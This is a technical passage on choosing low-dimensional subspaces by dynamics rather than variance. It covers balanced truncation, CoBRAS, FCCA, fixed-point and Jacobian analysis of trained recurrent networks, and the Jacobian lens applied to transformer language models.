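PCA keeps the first direction and balanced truncation keeps the second. The squared balanced value of each direction is the expected total squared output from typical activity along it, which is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. PCA would therefore discard the direction that produces 99% of this output.

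Balanced truncation also guarantees that the worst-case output error, relative to the size of the input, is at most twice the sum of the discarded balanced values (Ilak and Rowley, 2007, *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*). No linear model with k dimensions can have a worst-case error below the largest discarded value. Here the error lies between 0.1 and 0.2. If the two directions evolve independently, keeping only the first gives an error of at least 1.

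The ranking by balanced value doesn't depend on the units of the state. If we measure the first direction in units ten times as large, its controllability falls to 1 and its observability rises to 0.01, so its balanced value stays at 0.1. The two directions then have equal variance, so PCA can't rank one above the other. The units of the inputs and outputs still matter because they determine how much weight each input and output gets.

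Reducing the two Gramians separately means discarding the least controllable directions first and then the least observable of the rest. Ilak and Rowley report that this gives worse models than reducing them together, because a direction that inputs barely reach may have a very strong effect on the output.

In the earlier two-mode example, with all activity counted as output, the balanced values are 3.2 for the slow mode and 2.0 for the fast one. Balanced truncation keeps the slow mode, even though the fast one has four times the variance, because slow activity contributes to the output for longer. But unlike slow feature analysis, balanced truncation ranks modes partly by variance, so the fast mode would rank first if its variance exceeded 9.8.

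### Why the projections are oblique

PCA uses the same directions to compute the reduced state, Vᵀx, and to reconstruct activity from it, Vz. Balanced truncation computes the reduced state with Ψ and reconstructs activity with Φ. These generally span different subspaces, so the projection ΦΨᵀ is oblique, meaning it moves a state onto the span of Φ at a slant instead of at right angles. Φ has to represent the activity that inputs produce, while Ψ has to measure the parts of the state that will affect later outputs.

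The difference between directions that inputs reach and directions that drive later activity matters in non-normal systems. In the earlier example, a slow direction drives a fast one, and the fast direction has 5.5 times the variance of the slow one. But one unit of activity along the slow direction leads to 25 times as much total squared activity as one unit along the fast direction.

The one-dimensional balanced model computes its state as x_slow + 0.07 x_fast, almost entirely from the slow direction. It reconstructs activity with 1.43 units of fast activity for each unit of slow activity, because slow activity soon produces fast activity. The directions used to compute the state and to reconstruct activity are 51° apart. The model's eigenvalue is 0.946, close to the true 0.95. A linear model fitted to the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 0.47, which gives a decay time of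 1.3 steps instead of the true 19.5.

### Balanced models of fluid flows

A simulated flow can have 100,000 variables, so its Gramians are too large to compute directly. Balanced proper orthogonal decomposition approximates them from simulations. One set of simulations records the flow's states after a brief pulse from each input, and these states replace X in the method above. Another set simulates the adjoint system, which uses Aᵀ in place of A and carries sensitivity backwards from the outputs. The states from this set replace Y. YᵀX is then small enough for a singular value decomposition because its size depends on the number of stored states.

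If every variable is an output, each needs its own adjoint simulation. Ilak and Rowley avoid this by running PCA on the responses and treating only the leading components as outputs. PCA then determines what the model has to reproduce, but not which directions the model uses to reproduce it.

Ilak and Rowley compared balanced models with PCA models on small disturbances to smooth flow through a channel. These disturbances grow strongly before dying out because the dynamics are non-normal. In one case, the first six principal components contained 99.6% of the energy, yet even an eight-component PCA model got the timing of the oscillations wrong. A two-dimensional balanced model captured the frequency at which the flow responds most strongly. With ten dimensions, both methods worked well. The balanced model was also more robust to a change in conditions. When they halved the viscosity relative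 to the flow speed, a 12-dimensional PCA model became unstable and the balanced one did not.

They attribute most of the improvement to the oblique projection. In a flow example from *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2019), the starting state that led to the greatest growth had less than 4% of its energy in the first three principal components, so a three-component PCA model began with almost none of the disturbance it was supposed to follow.

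The main practical obstacle is obtaining the adjoint. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) notes that researchers usually cannot get adjoint information from an experiment, because they would need the system's equations. It is easier to get for artificial networks, since backpropagation computes the same kind of sensitivity.

### Nonlinear versions

In a nonlinear system, the least input energy needed to reach a state and the output energy that follows from it are no longer quadratic functions of the state, so two matrices cannot describe them. Scherpen's 1993 theory replaces the Gramians with these two energy functions. The balanced values then vary with the state, and a nonlinear change of coordinates replaces Φ and Ψ.

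Finding the energy functions requires solving difficult partial differential equations, whose solutions Corbin and Kramer approximate with polynomials. Their algorithms have computed energy functions for systems with up to 1,080 state variables, while the largest earlier example with this type of method had six. But the theory guarantees a suitable change of coordinates only near an equilibrium, and the balanced values of a nonlinear system are not unique.

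Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient*, take a route that relies on data from trajectories. Their method, CoBRAS, replaces W_c with the average of xxᵀ over states that the system visits. In place of W_o it uses

W_g = ⟨∇F(x) ∇F(x)ᵀ⟩,

where F(x) is the sequence of outputs over the next L steps and ∇F(x) contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the present state. A direction has a large value in W_g if small changes along it strongly affect later outputs. The remaining steps are the same as in balanced truncation. When the states are Gaussian, the sum of the squared discarded values gives an upper limit on the mean squared error in predicting the outputs from the reduced state.

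Otto and colleagues differentiate random combinations of outputs instead of every output, which gives the same matrix on average. Using gradients takes far less data than inferring sensitivity from outputs alone. If a linear map depends on only r directions of the state, r gradients are almost always enough to find them, whereas input and output pairs have to cover nearly every direction.

One comparison of these methods used a simulated jet with about 100,000 variables, in which small upstream disturbances grow as they travel downstream. Each model projected the true equations onto a 40-dimensional subspace. PCA reconstructed the flow best at nearly all times, but its forecasts missed the growth of the disturbance, probably because its leading components described the downstream flow. Balanced proper orthogonal decomposition, based on the flow near equilibrium, captured the early growth,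 but its forecasts then grew without bound. CoBRAS captured the growth and stayed physically plausible, though its later forecasts were inaccurate. Its results also depended on the number of dimensions, and for some choices its forecasts of the larger disturbances grew without bound.

An earlier method, presented in *Optimizing Oblique Projections for Nonlinear Systems using Trajectories* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2021), adjusts the projection directly to reduce forecast error. It treats the subspaces for reading and writing as separate unknowns and improves both by gradient descent. In the paper's version of the jet, 50 principal components contained 99.6% of the variance, but the model built from them forecast poorly and diverged from the true flow. The optimised projection was much more accurate, but the search for it needs a good starting point. In the 2022 experiments, a search that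 began from the principal components stalled after about 20 iterations, while one that began from the CoBRAS subspace reached a lower error.

### Feedback controllability components analysis

Balanced truncation doesn't account for where the inputs come from. In feedback control, a controller sets each input based on its observations of the system. Kumar and colleagues designed feedback controllability components analysis (FCCA) to find the subspace most useful to such a controller.

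The controller sees only the projected activity z(t) = Vᵀx(t). It has to estimate the full state from past values of z, then choose inputs that keep the state near a target without using too much energy. Let E be the covariance of the estimation error and K the matrix that gives the cost of correcting each possible state. FCCA looks for the projection that minimises

tr(EK).

Changing the coordinates of the state can make estimation look easier and correction look harder, or the reverse, but it does not change the eigenvalues of the product. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a small value favours subspaces that a controller with few internal variables could regulate.

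FCCA computes E and K without a fitted model. It computes E from the error in estimating x(t) from the last T values of z. For K, it uses an equivalence between correcting a state and estimating it backwards in time, and computes the error in estimating the rescaled state C₀⁻¹x(t) from the next T values of z. Both errors depend only on C₀ and the lagged covariances, and dynamical components analysis also uses only these. But the equivalence holds only for linear systems and one particular control objective, so the researcher cannot choose a different objective. C₀ also cannot be inverted when there are fewer states than units, which is a problem for whitening too.

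FCCA and PCA find the same subspace when the dynamics are symmetric and the noise is equal, and their subspaces differ more as the dynamics become less normal. For FCCA, the proof of this agreement shows that the slowest subspace is a stationary point of the objective, but Kumar and colleagues' proof that it is the best solution covers only the reduction from two dimensions to one. In simulations that switched between several sets of dynamics, the angle between the two subspaces was large throughout and depended only weakly on non-normality. Non-normality therefore governs the difference in the simple linear case, but other features of real activity could also contribute.

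In eight recordings of 98 to 120 neurons from one rat's hippocampus, the average angle between the two-dimensional FCCA and PCA subspaces exceeded 67.5°. In recordings from reaching monkeys, it averaged between 49° and 68°, depending on the task and brain area. These angles are large, though two random planes in a 100-dimensional space would typically be more than 80° apart. In the rat, the angles fell to about 45° as the number of subspace dimensions increased.

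FCCA also predicted the rat's position better than PCA at every number of dimensions tested. The gain peaked at 13 dimensions, where FCCA's R² was 112% higher. A table in the same paper lists a peak gain of 465%, averaged over sessions. This figure may be larger because a session's gain can peak where PCA's R² is close to zero, so even a small improvement is a large percentage. The absolute gains are easier to interpret. Averaged over 1 to 30 dimensions, they are roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in R² across the rat and monkey datasets.

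Kumar's doctoral thesis, *Normative Approaches to the Analysis of Neural Dynamics and Connectivity* (2024), develops the method further and compares FCCA with preferential subspace identification on the monkey recordings. FCCA decoded the cursor's velocity nearly as well, although it finds its subspace without using the behaviour. Kumar also found stronger rotations in FCCA subspaces and stronger amplification of activity in PCA subspaces.

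### What decoding can say about control

These results show that the FCCA subspace contains more linearly readable information about behaviour than a PCA subspace of the same size, but not that the brain controls activity through it. Kumar and colleagues inferred controllability from the covariances, assuming that the dynamics are linear and the unseen inputs are white noise. They did not measure the inputs to the recorded neurons or stimulate the neurons along the chosen directions.

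Other properties of the subspace could explain the better decoding. FCCA favours activity whose past and future reveal the state of the whole population, and a rat's position changes gradually and predictably. Dynamical components analysis, which has no control objective, also decoded position from hippocampal activity better than PCA did. FCCA's advantage over PCA is therefore not specific evidence for feedback control.

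A direction can predict an output well without influencing it. Suppose x₁ drives both the output and x₂ one step later, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.95 with the output. Predicting the output from x₂ gives an R² of 0.90, but changing x₂ has no effect on the output, so its observability is zero. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in vision research. Deep networks that accurately predict how neurons respond to natural images vary widely in how well they can generate images that drive those neurons to a chosen level.

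Evidence about control has to come from interventions. Kao and Hennequin describe a study in which researchers used the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* to predict which types of neuron its nervous system needs to control the muscles. Nobody had previously linked one of these types to movement. When the researchers destroyed the neurons of this type, the worms had small but significant movement impairments.

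## Fixed points and Jacobians in recurrent networks

The Gramians in the previous section require a transition matrix, and a nonlinear network has no single one. But we know a trained network's update rule and can differentiate it. Near states that barely change from one step to the next, the Jacobian of the update rule serves as a local transition matrix. Its slow eigenvectors span a subspace determined by the update rule rather than by the variance of the activations.

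*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) showed how to find the fixed points of a trained recurrent network and analyze the Jacobian at each one. Researchers have since used this method to work out how networks store memories, accumulate evidence and classify text.

### Searching for slow states

Write the network as h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)), where h is its state and u its input. The method has six steps:

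1. Choose a constant input u*. If the network normally receives brief pulses, this is usually zero. If it receives a steady instruction, use the instruction.
2. Run the network on its task and sample hundreds or thousands of the states it visits.
3. From each sampled state, use gradient-based optimisation to minimise q(h) = |h − F(h, u*)|², the squared distance that the state moves in one step.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a small threshold. If q is zero up to numerical error, the state is a fixed point. Otherwise it is a slow point.
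5. At each of these points h*, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state.
6. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J, and keep the eigenvectors of the slow modes.

A small displacement δ from h* then follows a linear system,

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t) + J_in (u(t) − u*),

where J_in contains the derivatives with respect to the input. At a slow point there is also a constant term, F(h*, u*) − h*, which Sussillo and Barak found to be negligible in practice.

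Minimising q can find both stable fixed points and saddle points, because q is zero at every fixed point. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable ones. Saddle points attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. They often lie between two stable states and determine which of the two the network goes to.

The search can also end at a local minimum of q where the network's state still changes. The gradient of q is 2(I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h, u*)), so it can be zero away from a fixed point only if I − J has no inverse, meaning J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost, because one can remain after a small change to the network removes a pair of fixed points. In their two-variable example, trajectories still funnel through the ghost and slow down near it.

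The eigenvalues of J describe how small displacements from h* evolve, as in a linear system. A displacement along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue close to 1 persists, so the network can use that direction as a memory. A fixed point is stable if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, and unstable in some direction if any is above 1. When a network is described in continuous time, slow directions instead have eigenvalues near 0, and unstable directions have eigenvalues with positive real parts.

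Some researchers use the largest eigenvalue to compare the stability of different networks. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) trained networks on working-memory tasks, constraining each network's connections with one person's brain scan. They took a smaller value during the memory delay as a sign of more stable memories. This makes sense if each memory is a separate fixed point, but if memories lie along a continuous line, a smaller eigenvalue means that the network forgets faster.

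### Right and left eigenvectors

Each eigenvalue λ of J has a right and a left eigenvector. The right eigenvector r satisfies J r = λ r and is the pattern of activity that persists. The left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ and determines which inputs create that pattern. If we scale them so that ℓᵀr = 1, a perturbation v to the state adds ℓᵀv units of the pattern, and λᵏℓᵀv units remain after k steps. The two eigenvectors point the same way when J is normal but can differ greatly when it is not.

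For example, let

J = [0.98, 0.5; 0, 0.3].

The eigenvalues are 0.98, with a decay time of about 50 steps, and 0.3, with a decay time of less than one step. For the slow eigenvalue, the right eigenvector is r = (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is ℓ = (1, 0.74), where 0.74 is 0.5/(0.98 − 0.3). Activity persists only along the first coordinate, but inputs to either coordinate can produce this persistent activity.

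| Steps after a unit input to the second coordinate | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The input soon fades from the second coordinate but leaves about 0.74 units of the slow pattern, which then decays by 2% per step. The first coordinate peaks a little lower, at 0.67, because part of the pattern decays before the input has finished passing to the first coordinate.

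PCA would find r but not ℓ. If independent noise with variance 1 enters each coordinate, the steady-state variance is 38 along the first coordinate and 1.1 along the second, and the first principal component is within half a degree of r. A third of the variance along the first coordinate comes from noise that entered through the second, but the covariance matrix would be almost the same if we removed the coupling and multiplied the first coordinate's noise variance by 1.5.

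To project onto the slow mode, we therefore compute its coordinate with ℓ and reconstruct the activity with r. This is an oblique projection, like the one in balanced truncation.

### Memories that networks learned to build

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on three trained networks. One of them, with 1,000 units, had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input channels. They started the search from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and held the eight possible memories, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

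To check that the network used the saddles to switch between memories, they took a pulse that normally flips one bit and varied its strength. As they strengthened the pulse, the trajectory came closer to a saddle and eventually crossed to the other memory. They plotted the memories and saddles along the first three principal components, but did not use PCA to find them. The input pulses moved the activity in other directions, so they needed a plot with the input direction as one axis to show this experiment.

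Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, depending on a constant input. The search for fixed points had to use the correct input for each frequency, because the fixed points did not exist without it. Each oscillation had a fixed point in its middle with two unstable directions, and the rotation speed given by their eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. The match held even though the activity stayed far from the fixed point, because the linear term in the approximation was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for every frequency.

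The remaining network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which required remembering two continuous values. It had only two true fixed points, so a search for exact fixed points alone would have missed the slow points that held the memory. These slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and each had two slow modes. Without input, the network's state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds but hardly moved in the 30 seconds of a normal trial.

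Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network's update rule at each moment with the linear rule from the nearest of 2,000 slow points. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store its value and shift the previous value into the older slot. The linear version stored new values accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was less accurate at shifting previous values, with an error of 0.074. They also tested the original network separately with random noise added to its connections. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place and drift along it was faster, but the network could still do the task.

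### Selecting evidence by context

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, applied the method to a network that had to choose which evidence to use. They first recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the moving-dots task described earlier, in which the monkeys had to judge motion in one context and colour in the other. They pooled 388 recordings of single neurons with 1,014 of small groups, kept 12 principal components to reduce noise, and used regression to find directions for choice, motion, colour and context.

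In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion moved prefrontal activity further along the motion direction than moderate irrelevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the monkey's choices. This suggests that the brain did not filter out the irrelevant evidence before it reached the prefrontal cortex. The directions for motion and choice also stayed about the same in both contexts, so context did not work by rotating either of them. The other monkey's responses to motion were similar, but its responses to colour were ambiguous.

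Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on an analogous task, and it reproduced the main features of the recordings. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) summarises how such a network works. In each context, the network has an approximate line attractor, a line of nearly fixed points along which it accumulates evidence. The slowest right eigenvector points along this line and gives the direction of the choice. The corresponding left eigenvector, called the selection vector, overlaps with the relevant input and is almost orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

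Both relevant and irrelevant evidence therefore enter the network, but only the relevant evidence has a lasting effect. The irrelevant evidence moves the activity briefly, and then this effect decays. A plot of high-variance directions can show both movements, but we need the left eigenvector to explain why only one lasts.

The network shows that this mechanism can solve the task, but not that the brain uses it. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted models to recordings from this task and could not determine from them whether context changes the recurrent dynamics or the input directions. The recordings are also too complex to be described by a single line. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that prefrontal cortex represents decisions in several dimensions, with an early phase of linear accumulation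 followed by rotation.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Line attractors also appear in networks that process real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each type, using a threshold that kept the change in a typical unit's activation below 0.0001 per step.

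Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained on Yelp reviews. Its approximate fixed points formed a curve. The slowest mode had a decay time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. Over an average review of 175 words, the slowest mode would therefore keep 84% of an early word's effect and the next two 17%.

The slowest right eigenvector pointed along the curve, and the curve lined up with the weights that produce the network's answer. Computing ℓᵀJ_in x for individual words x showed what the network stored. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero, so the network was mostly adding up positive and negative words.

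PCA gave nearly the same slow direction here. The first two or three components captured about 90% of the variance of the visited states and most of the variation among the fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues confirmed the curve with a nonlinear method applied to the full state space, so its shape was not an artefact of the projection. The agreement makes sense because a network that accumulates evidence along a persistent direction also accumulates variance there. PCA alone would not have given the decay times or shown which words the network stores.

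Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, trained recurrent networks to answer 24 yes-or-no questions about the position of a point in a plane, given noisy observations of it. The trajectories ended on a two-dimensional sheet, and fixed points covered the whole sheet. The first three principal components held about 85% of the variance. Every fixed point had two slow modes, while the other modes decayed much faster. The sheet did not form when they trained a network without noise, so it depended on averaging the observations being useful for the task.

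Linearisation reproduced the sentiment network's behaviour less well. Linearising around the nearest fixed point gave a one-step error of around 10% of the length of the state. That may be large compared with the distance the state moves in one step, and the errors accumulated over a review. The linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. But a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the lost accuracy came from the approximation and not from the limits of linear dynamics.

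The same mechanism appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset. One exception was a standard recurrent network without gates, trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation.

### Words that change the meaning of later words

Adding up the effects of individual words cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied how such phrases are processed by a GRU, another gated network, trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review reduced the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

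They looked for words that change how the network responds to the next word. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started from a point on the line attractor, fed in the word and measured how much J_in changed. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and some less obvious ones, such as "zero" and "two".

These words push the state away from the line, and it returns over the next 5 to 10 tokens. While it is away, J_in is different, so the network responds differently to the words that follow. After "not", positive words become less positive and negative words less negative. After "extremely", both become stronger.

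These movements lie outside the first two principal components, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report that they could find them only by looking at the change in J_in. Choosing slow modes would not have singled them out either, because they decay with average time constants of only 2.6 and 4.3 tokens (eigenvalues of about 0.68 and 0.79). A subspace can therefore contain the slowest and most variable directions and still omit an essential part of the computation.

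A single linear system would also miss the effect, because its response to an input does not depend on its state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo modelled this dependence by adding terms to J_in that grow in proportion to the state's distance from the line along a few directions. One such term captured 83% of the variation in J_in across the modifying words, two captured 96% and three 98%.

PCA became useful when it was applied only to the states reached just after a modifying word, with the direction of the line attractor removed. Two components then explained 96.2% of the variance.

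To test whether the network needed this plane, they removed it from the state at every step. This disrupted the effect of context, but the network still added up positive and negative words. They also found that the network's starting state lies far from the line and acts like the word "extremely", so that early words count for more. Removing the plane from the starting state alone had a small effect, reducing test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane had no effect.

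They then added what they had learned to the bag-of-words model, including the fading effects of modifier words and extra weight for the start and end of a review. On Yelp reviews, this raised accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB film reviews, there was hardly any gap to explain, since the GRU scored 89.63% and the original bag-of-words model 89.47%.

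### More categories than attractors

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tested whether a network that chooses between several categories has one stable fixed point for each. They studied small networks that classify voice commands by intent, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Their main dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents. They searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 visited states, with the input set to zero.

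| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Standard, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks had seven stable points. Yet in the networks tested for clustering, the final states of the sentences formed seven clear clusters, each close to the output layer's direction for the corresponding intent. A cluster therefore does not need its own attractor. A command such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison" has only seven words, and the network gives its answer right after the last word, so the state does not have to settle.

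Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues interpret the saddles as a hierarchy that trajectories pass through as the network processes a sentence, but the counts alone do not show this. A stronger test would be to perturb sentences that end near the boundary between two intents and see whether their trajectories approach a saddle, as Sussillo and Barak did with pulses of different strengths.

They also used PCA to estimate how many dimensions the networks use. Earlier work on text classification suggested one fewer than the number of categories, or six here. With 20 units, a GRU needed four components to reach 95% of the variance and an LSTM needed five. This suggests a more compact solution than expected, but it does not show that the other directions are unused. In the sentiment network, a similar cut-off could easily have dropped the plane that handled words such as "not".

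### Learning the expansion points with the network

The standard method produces a list of fixed points but does not specify which one to use for a given state, and the errors of its linear approximation accumulate over time. Smith and colleagues address both problems with the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS), which they train together with the recurrent network.

At each step, a small neural network called the expansion network takes the current state a(t−1) and outputs an expansion point e(t). The next state is then

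a(t) = e(t) + J(a(t−1) − e(t)) + J_in(u(t) − u*),

where J and J_in are the derivatives of the recurrent network's update rule F at e(t). The linear rules therefore have no parameters of their own. Training minimises the sum of four terms, each with its own weight:

- the recurrent network's error on the task
- the linear system's error on the task
- the squared distance between e(t) and F(e(t), u*), which pushes expansion points towards fixed points
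- the squared distance between the states of the two systems.

The expansion point can move continuously, unlike the regimes of an ordinary switching linear model. The system can therefore follow a line attractor without dividing it into pieces, and the researcher does not have to choose the number of regimes.

Smith and colleagues tested JSLDS on the three-bit memory task and on a version of Mante and colleagues' context task, with ten training runs for each method. JSLDS approximated its recurrent network more accurately than the standard method did, even though the standard method received the true previous state at every step and JSLDS ran through whole trials without correction.

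The improvement comes partly from changing the network. In the three-bit task, training with JSLDS produced a different arrangement of fixed points from ordinary training. Continuing to train an already trained network with JSLDS also changed its fixed points to the new arrangement. JSLDS is therefore better suited to training a network that will be easy to analyse than to explaining one that already exists. It had less effect in the context task, where the network had one eigenvalue of 1 in each context and its other modes decayed quickly, much as in the standard solution.

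That experiment also shows how to combine many local eigenvectors into one subspace. The researchers averaged the slowest right eigenvector over the expansion points, then combined it with the input directions for motion and colour and made the three orthogonal. Averaging works when the line attractor is fairly straight, but on a strongly curved one the slow direction changes from point to point, so a single average would describe only part of the attractor.

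JSLDS can also replace the generator in LFADS, the model described earlier that infers dynamics from recordings. In a model of 202 neurons in a reaching monkey, JSLDS used the same linear system at every step of all the trials examined. Four of that system's five leading rotation planes roughly matched planes that jPCA found, with angles of 30 to 40 degrees between them. This match supports the analysis of the fitted model, but because jPCA was describing the same model, it isn't evidence that the model describes the brain correctly.

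### Limits of linearisation

Fixed points depend on the input held constant. In the context task, the line attractor for motion does not exist when the network receives the cue for colour. Text is harder because the input changes at every step, so fixed points at zero input describe what would happen if the text stopped. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their linearisation with the average word vector as input and got the same results, but that average was almost zero. Holding the input at several real words would be a stricter check.

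The search can also miss points. Starting it from states the network has visited focuses it on the regions the network uses, and repeating it until no new points appear makes a gap less likely, but neither guarantees a complete list. Unusual inputs could also take the network to a region the researcher never sampled. Smith and colleagues mention an alternative search based on directional fibers, which are curves through state space along which the network's motion stays parallel to a single line. When the slow points form a continuous line or sheet, the number found depends only on how many searches the researcher ran.

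Each linear approximation holds only near its own point. For it to be useful, Sussillo and Barak say the linear term must be larger than the constant term, which favours slow points, and larger than the quadratic term, which limits how far from the point the approximation can be used. Both conditions are easy to check in an artificial network. Running the linear system for many steps and comparing it with the network also helps, since a modest one-step error can build up, as it does in the sentiment classifier.

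The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies linearisation near a fixed point, does not apply if the fixed point is not hyperbolic, meaning that an eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a magnitude of exactly 1. For example, the rules x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)³ and x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)³ both have a derivative of 1 at zero, but small displacements shrink under the first and grow under the second. A perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1 at every point, so the theorem does not cover one of the method's most common uses.

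Smith and colleagues reply that this has not seemed to be a major problem in practice. One reason may be that tasks are short. Over a 175-word review, a displacement shrinks by 16% if the eigenvalue is 0.999 and grows by 19% if it is 1.001, so the network can work either way. When the difference matters, running the network from its slow points shows where it drifts.

Eigenvalues also don't show the temporary growth that can occur when the dynamics are non-normal. With J = [0.98, 0.5; 0, 0.3], for example, a well-chosen unit displacement grows by 16% over three steps before it decays. The largest singular value of Jᵏ is worth computing alongside the eigenvalues because it gives the greatest possible growth after k steps. The corresponding singular vectors give the displacement that grows most and its direction after those k steps.

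Eigenvectors are straight, but the paths and boundaries that organise a nonlinear network usually curve. These belong to its invariant manifolds, which are sets of states that trajectories never leave. The unstable manifold of a saddle contains the paths that lead away from it. Sussillo and Barak traced these paths by starting the network slightly to either side of the saddle, along its unstable direction. The stable manifold contains the states that lead into the saddle, and it often forms the boundary between two outcomes, as Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues explain. In a network with 1,000 units, the stable manifold of a saddle with one unstable direction has 999 dimensions, too many to map in full. But a researcher can find where a particular trajectory crosses it by varying the strength of an input until the outcome changes.

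Finally, the method needs the network's equations. To apply it to a brain, researchers first have to fit a model, and the fixed points they find belong to that model. A transformer's equations are known, but each layer applies a different rule, so the vertical trajectory generally has no fixed point to linearise around.

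## Jacobian-based subspaces in transformers

Fixed-point analysis does not apply to most transformers, because the update rule changes from layer to layer and the input changes from token to token. A vector halfway through a 36-layer model also has only 18 updates left, too few for long-run stability to matter much.

Researchers can still compute how a small change at one layer affects a later one. Let h_ℓ(t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. The effect on the final layer at the same or a later token t′ is, to first order, the Jacobian

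K = ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

Attention carries changes from each token to later ones, so there is a separate matrix for every pair of positions. The network applies K only once, so the singular vectors of K are more useful than its eigenvectors. The right singular vectors are directions at layer ℓ, the left singular vectors are directions of their effects at the final layer, and the singular values s give the size of those effects.

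Lyapunov exponents, the usual measure of how fast small changes grow, describe growth over infinitely many steps. Because a transformer has finitely many layers, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, use the finite-time version, (log s)/T, where s is the factor by which a change grows over T layers. A change that triples over 18 layers has an exponent of 0.061, or average growth of about 6% per layer.

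Each Jacobian holds for one prompt and one pair of positions. To find directions that matter in a layer generally, researchers must combine many Jacobians, and the method they use affects which directions they find.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic to find activity that a language model could put into words. It has four steps:

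1. Run the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like its training data.
2. Use backpropagation to compute the Jacobians from layer ℓ to the final layer, or to the layer just before it.
3. Average them over prompts, starting positions t and positions t′ ≥ t. The result is a single matrix, J_ℓ.
4. Multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

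Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Moving an activation slightly along the row for "spider" raises the score of "spider", on average, at the current position and later ones. Researchers read an activation by replacing all the remaining layers with J_ℓ and checking which tokens score highest. The older logit lens uses the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was among the top tokens read from the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation so far from the output.

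There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added with positive weights. This set is not a subspace, so someone who needs one can take the leading right singular vectors of J_ℓ instead.

The J-space holds little of the variance. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random vectors did. A projection chosen by variance could therefore lose much of the activity in the J-space.

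### Interventions on the lens directions

To test whether this small share matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in only 5%.

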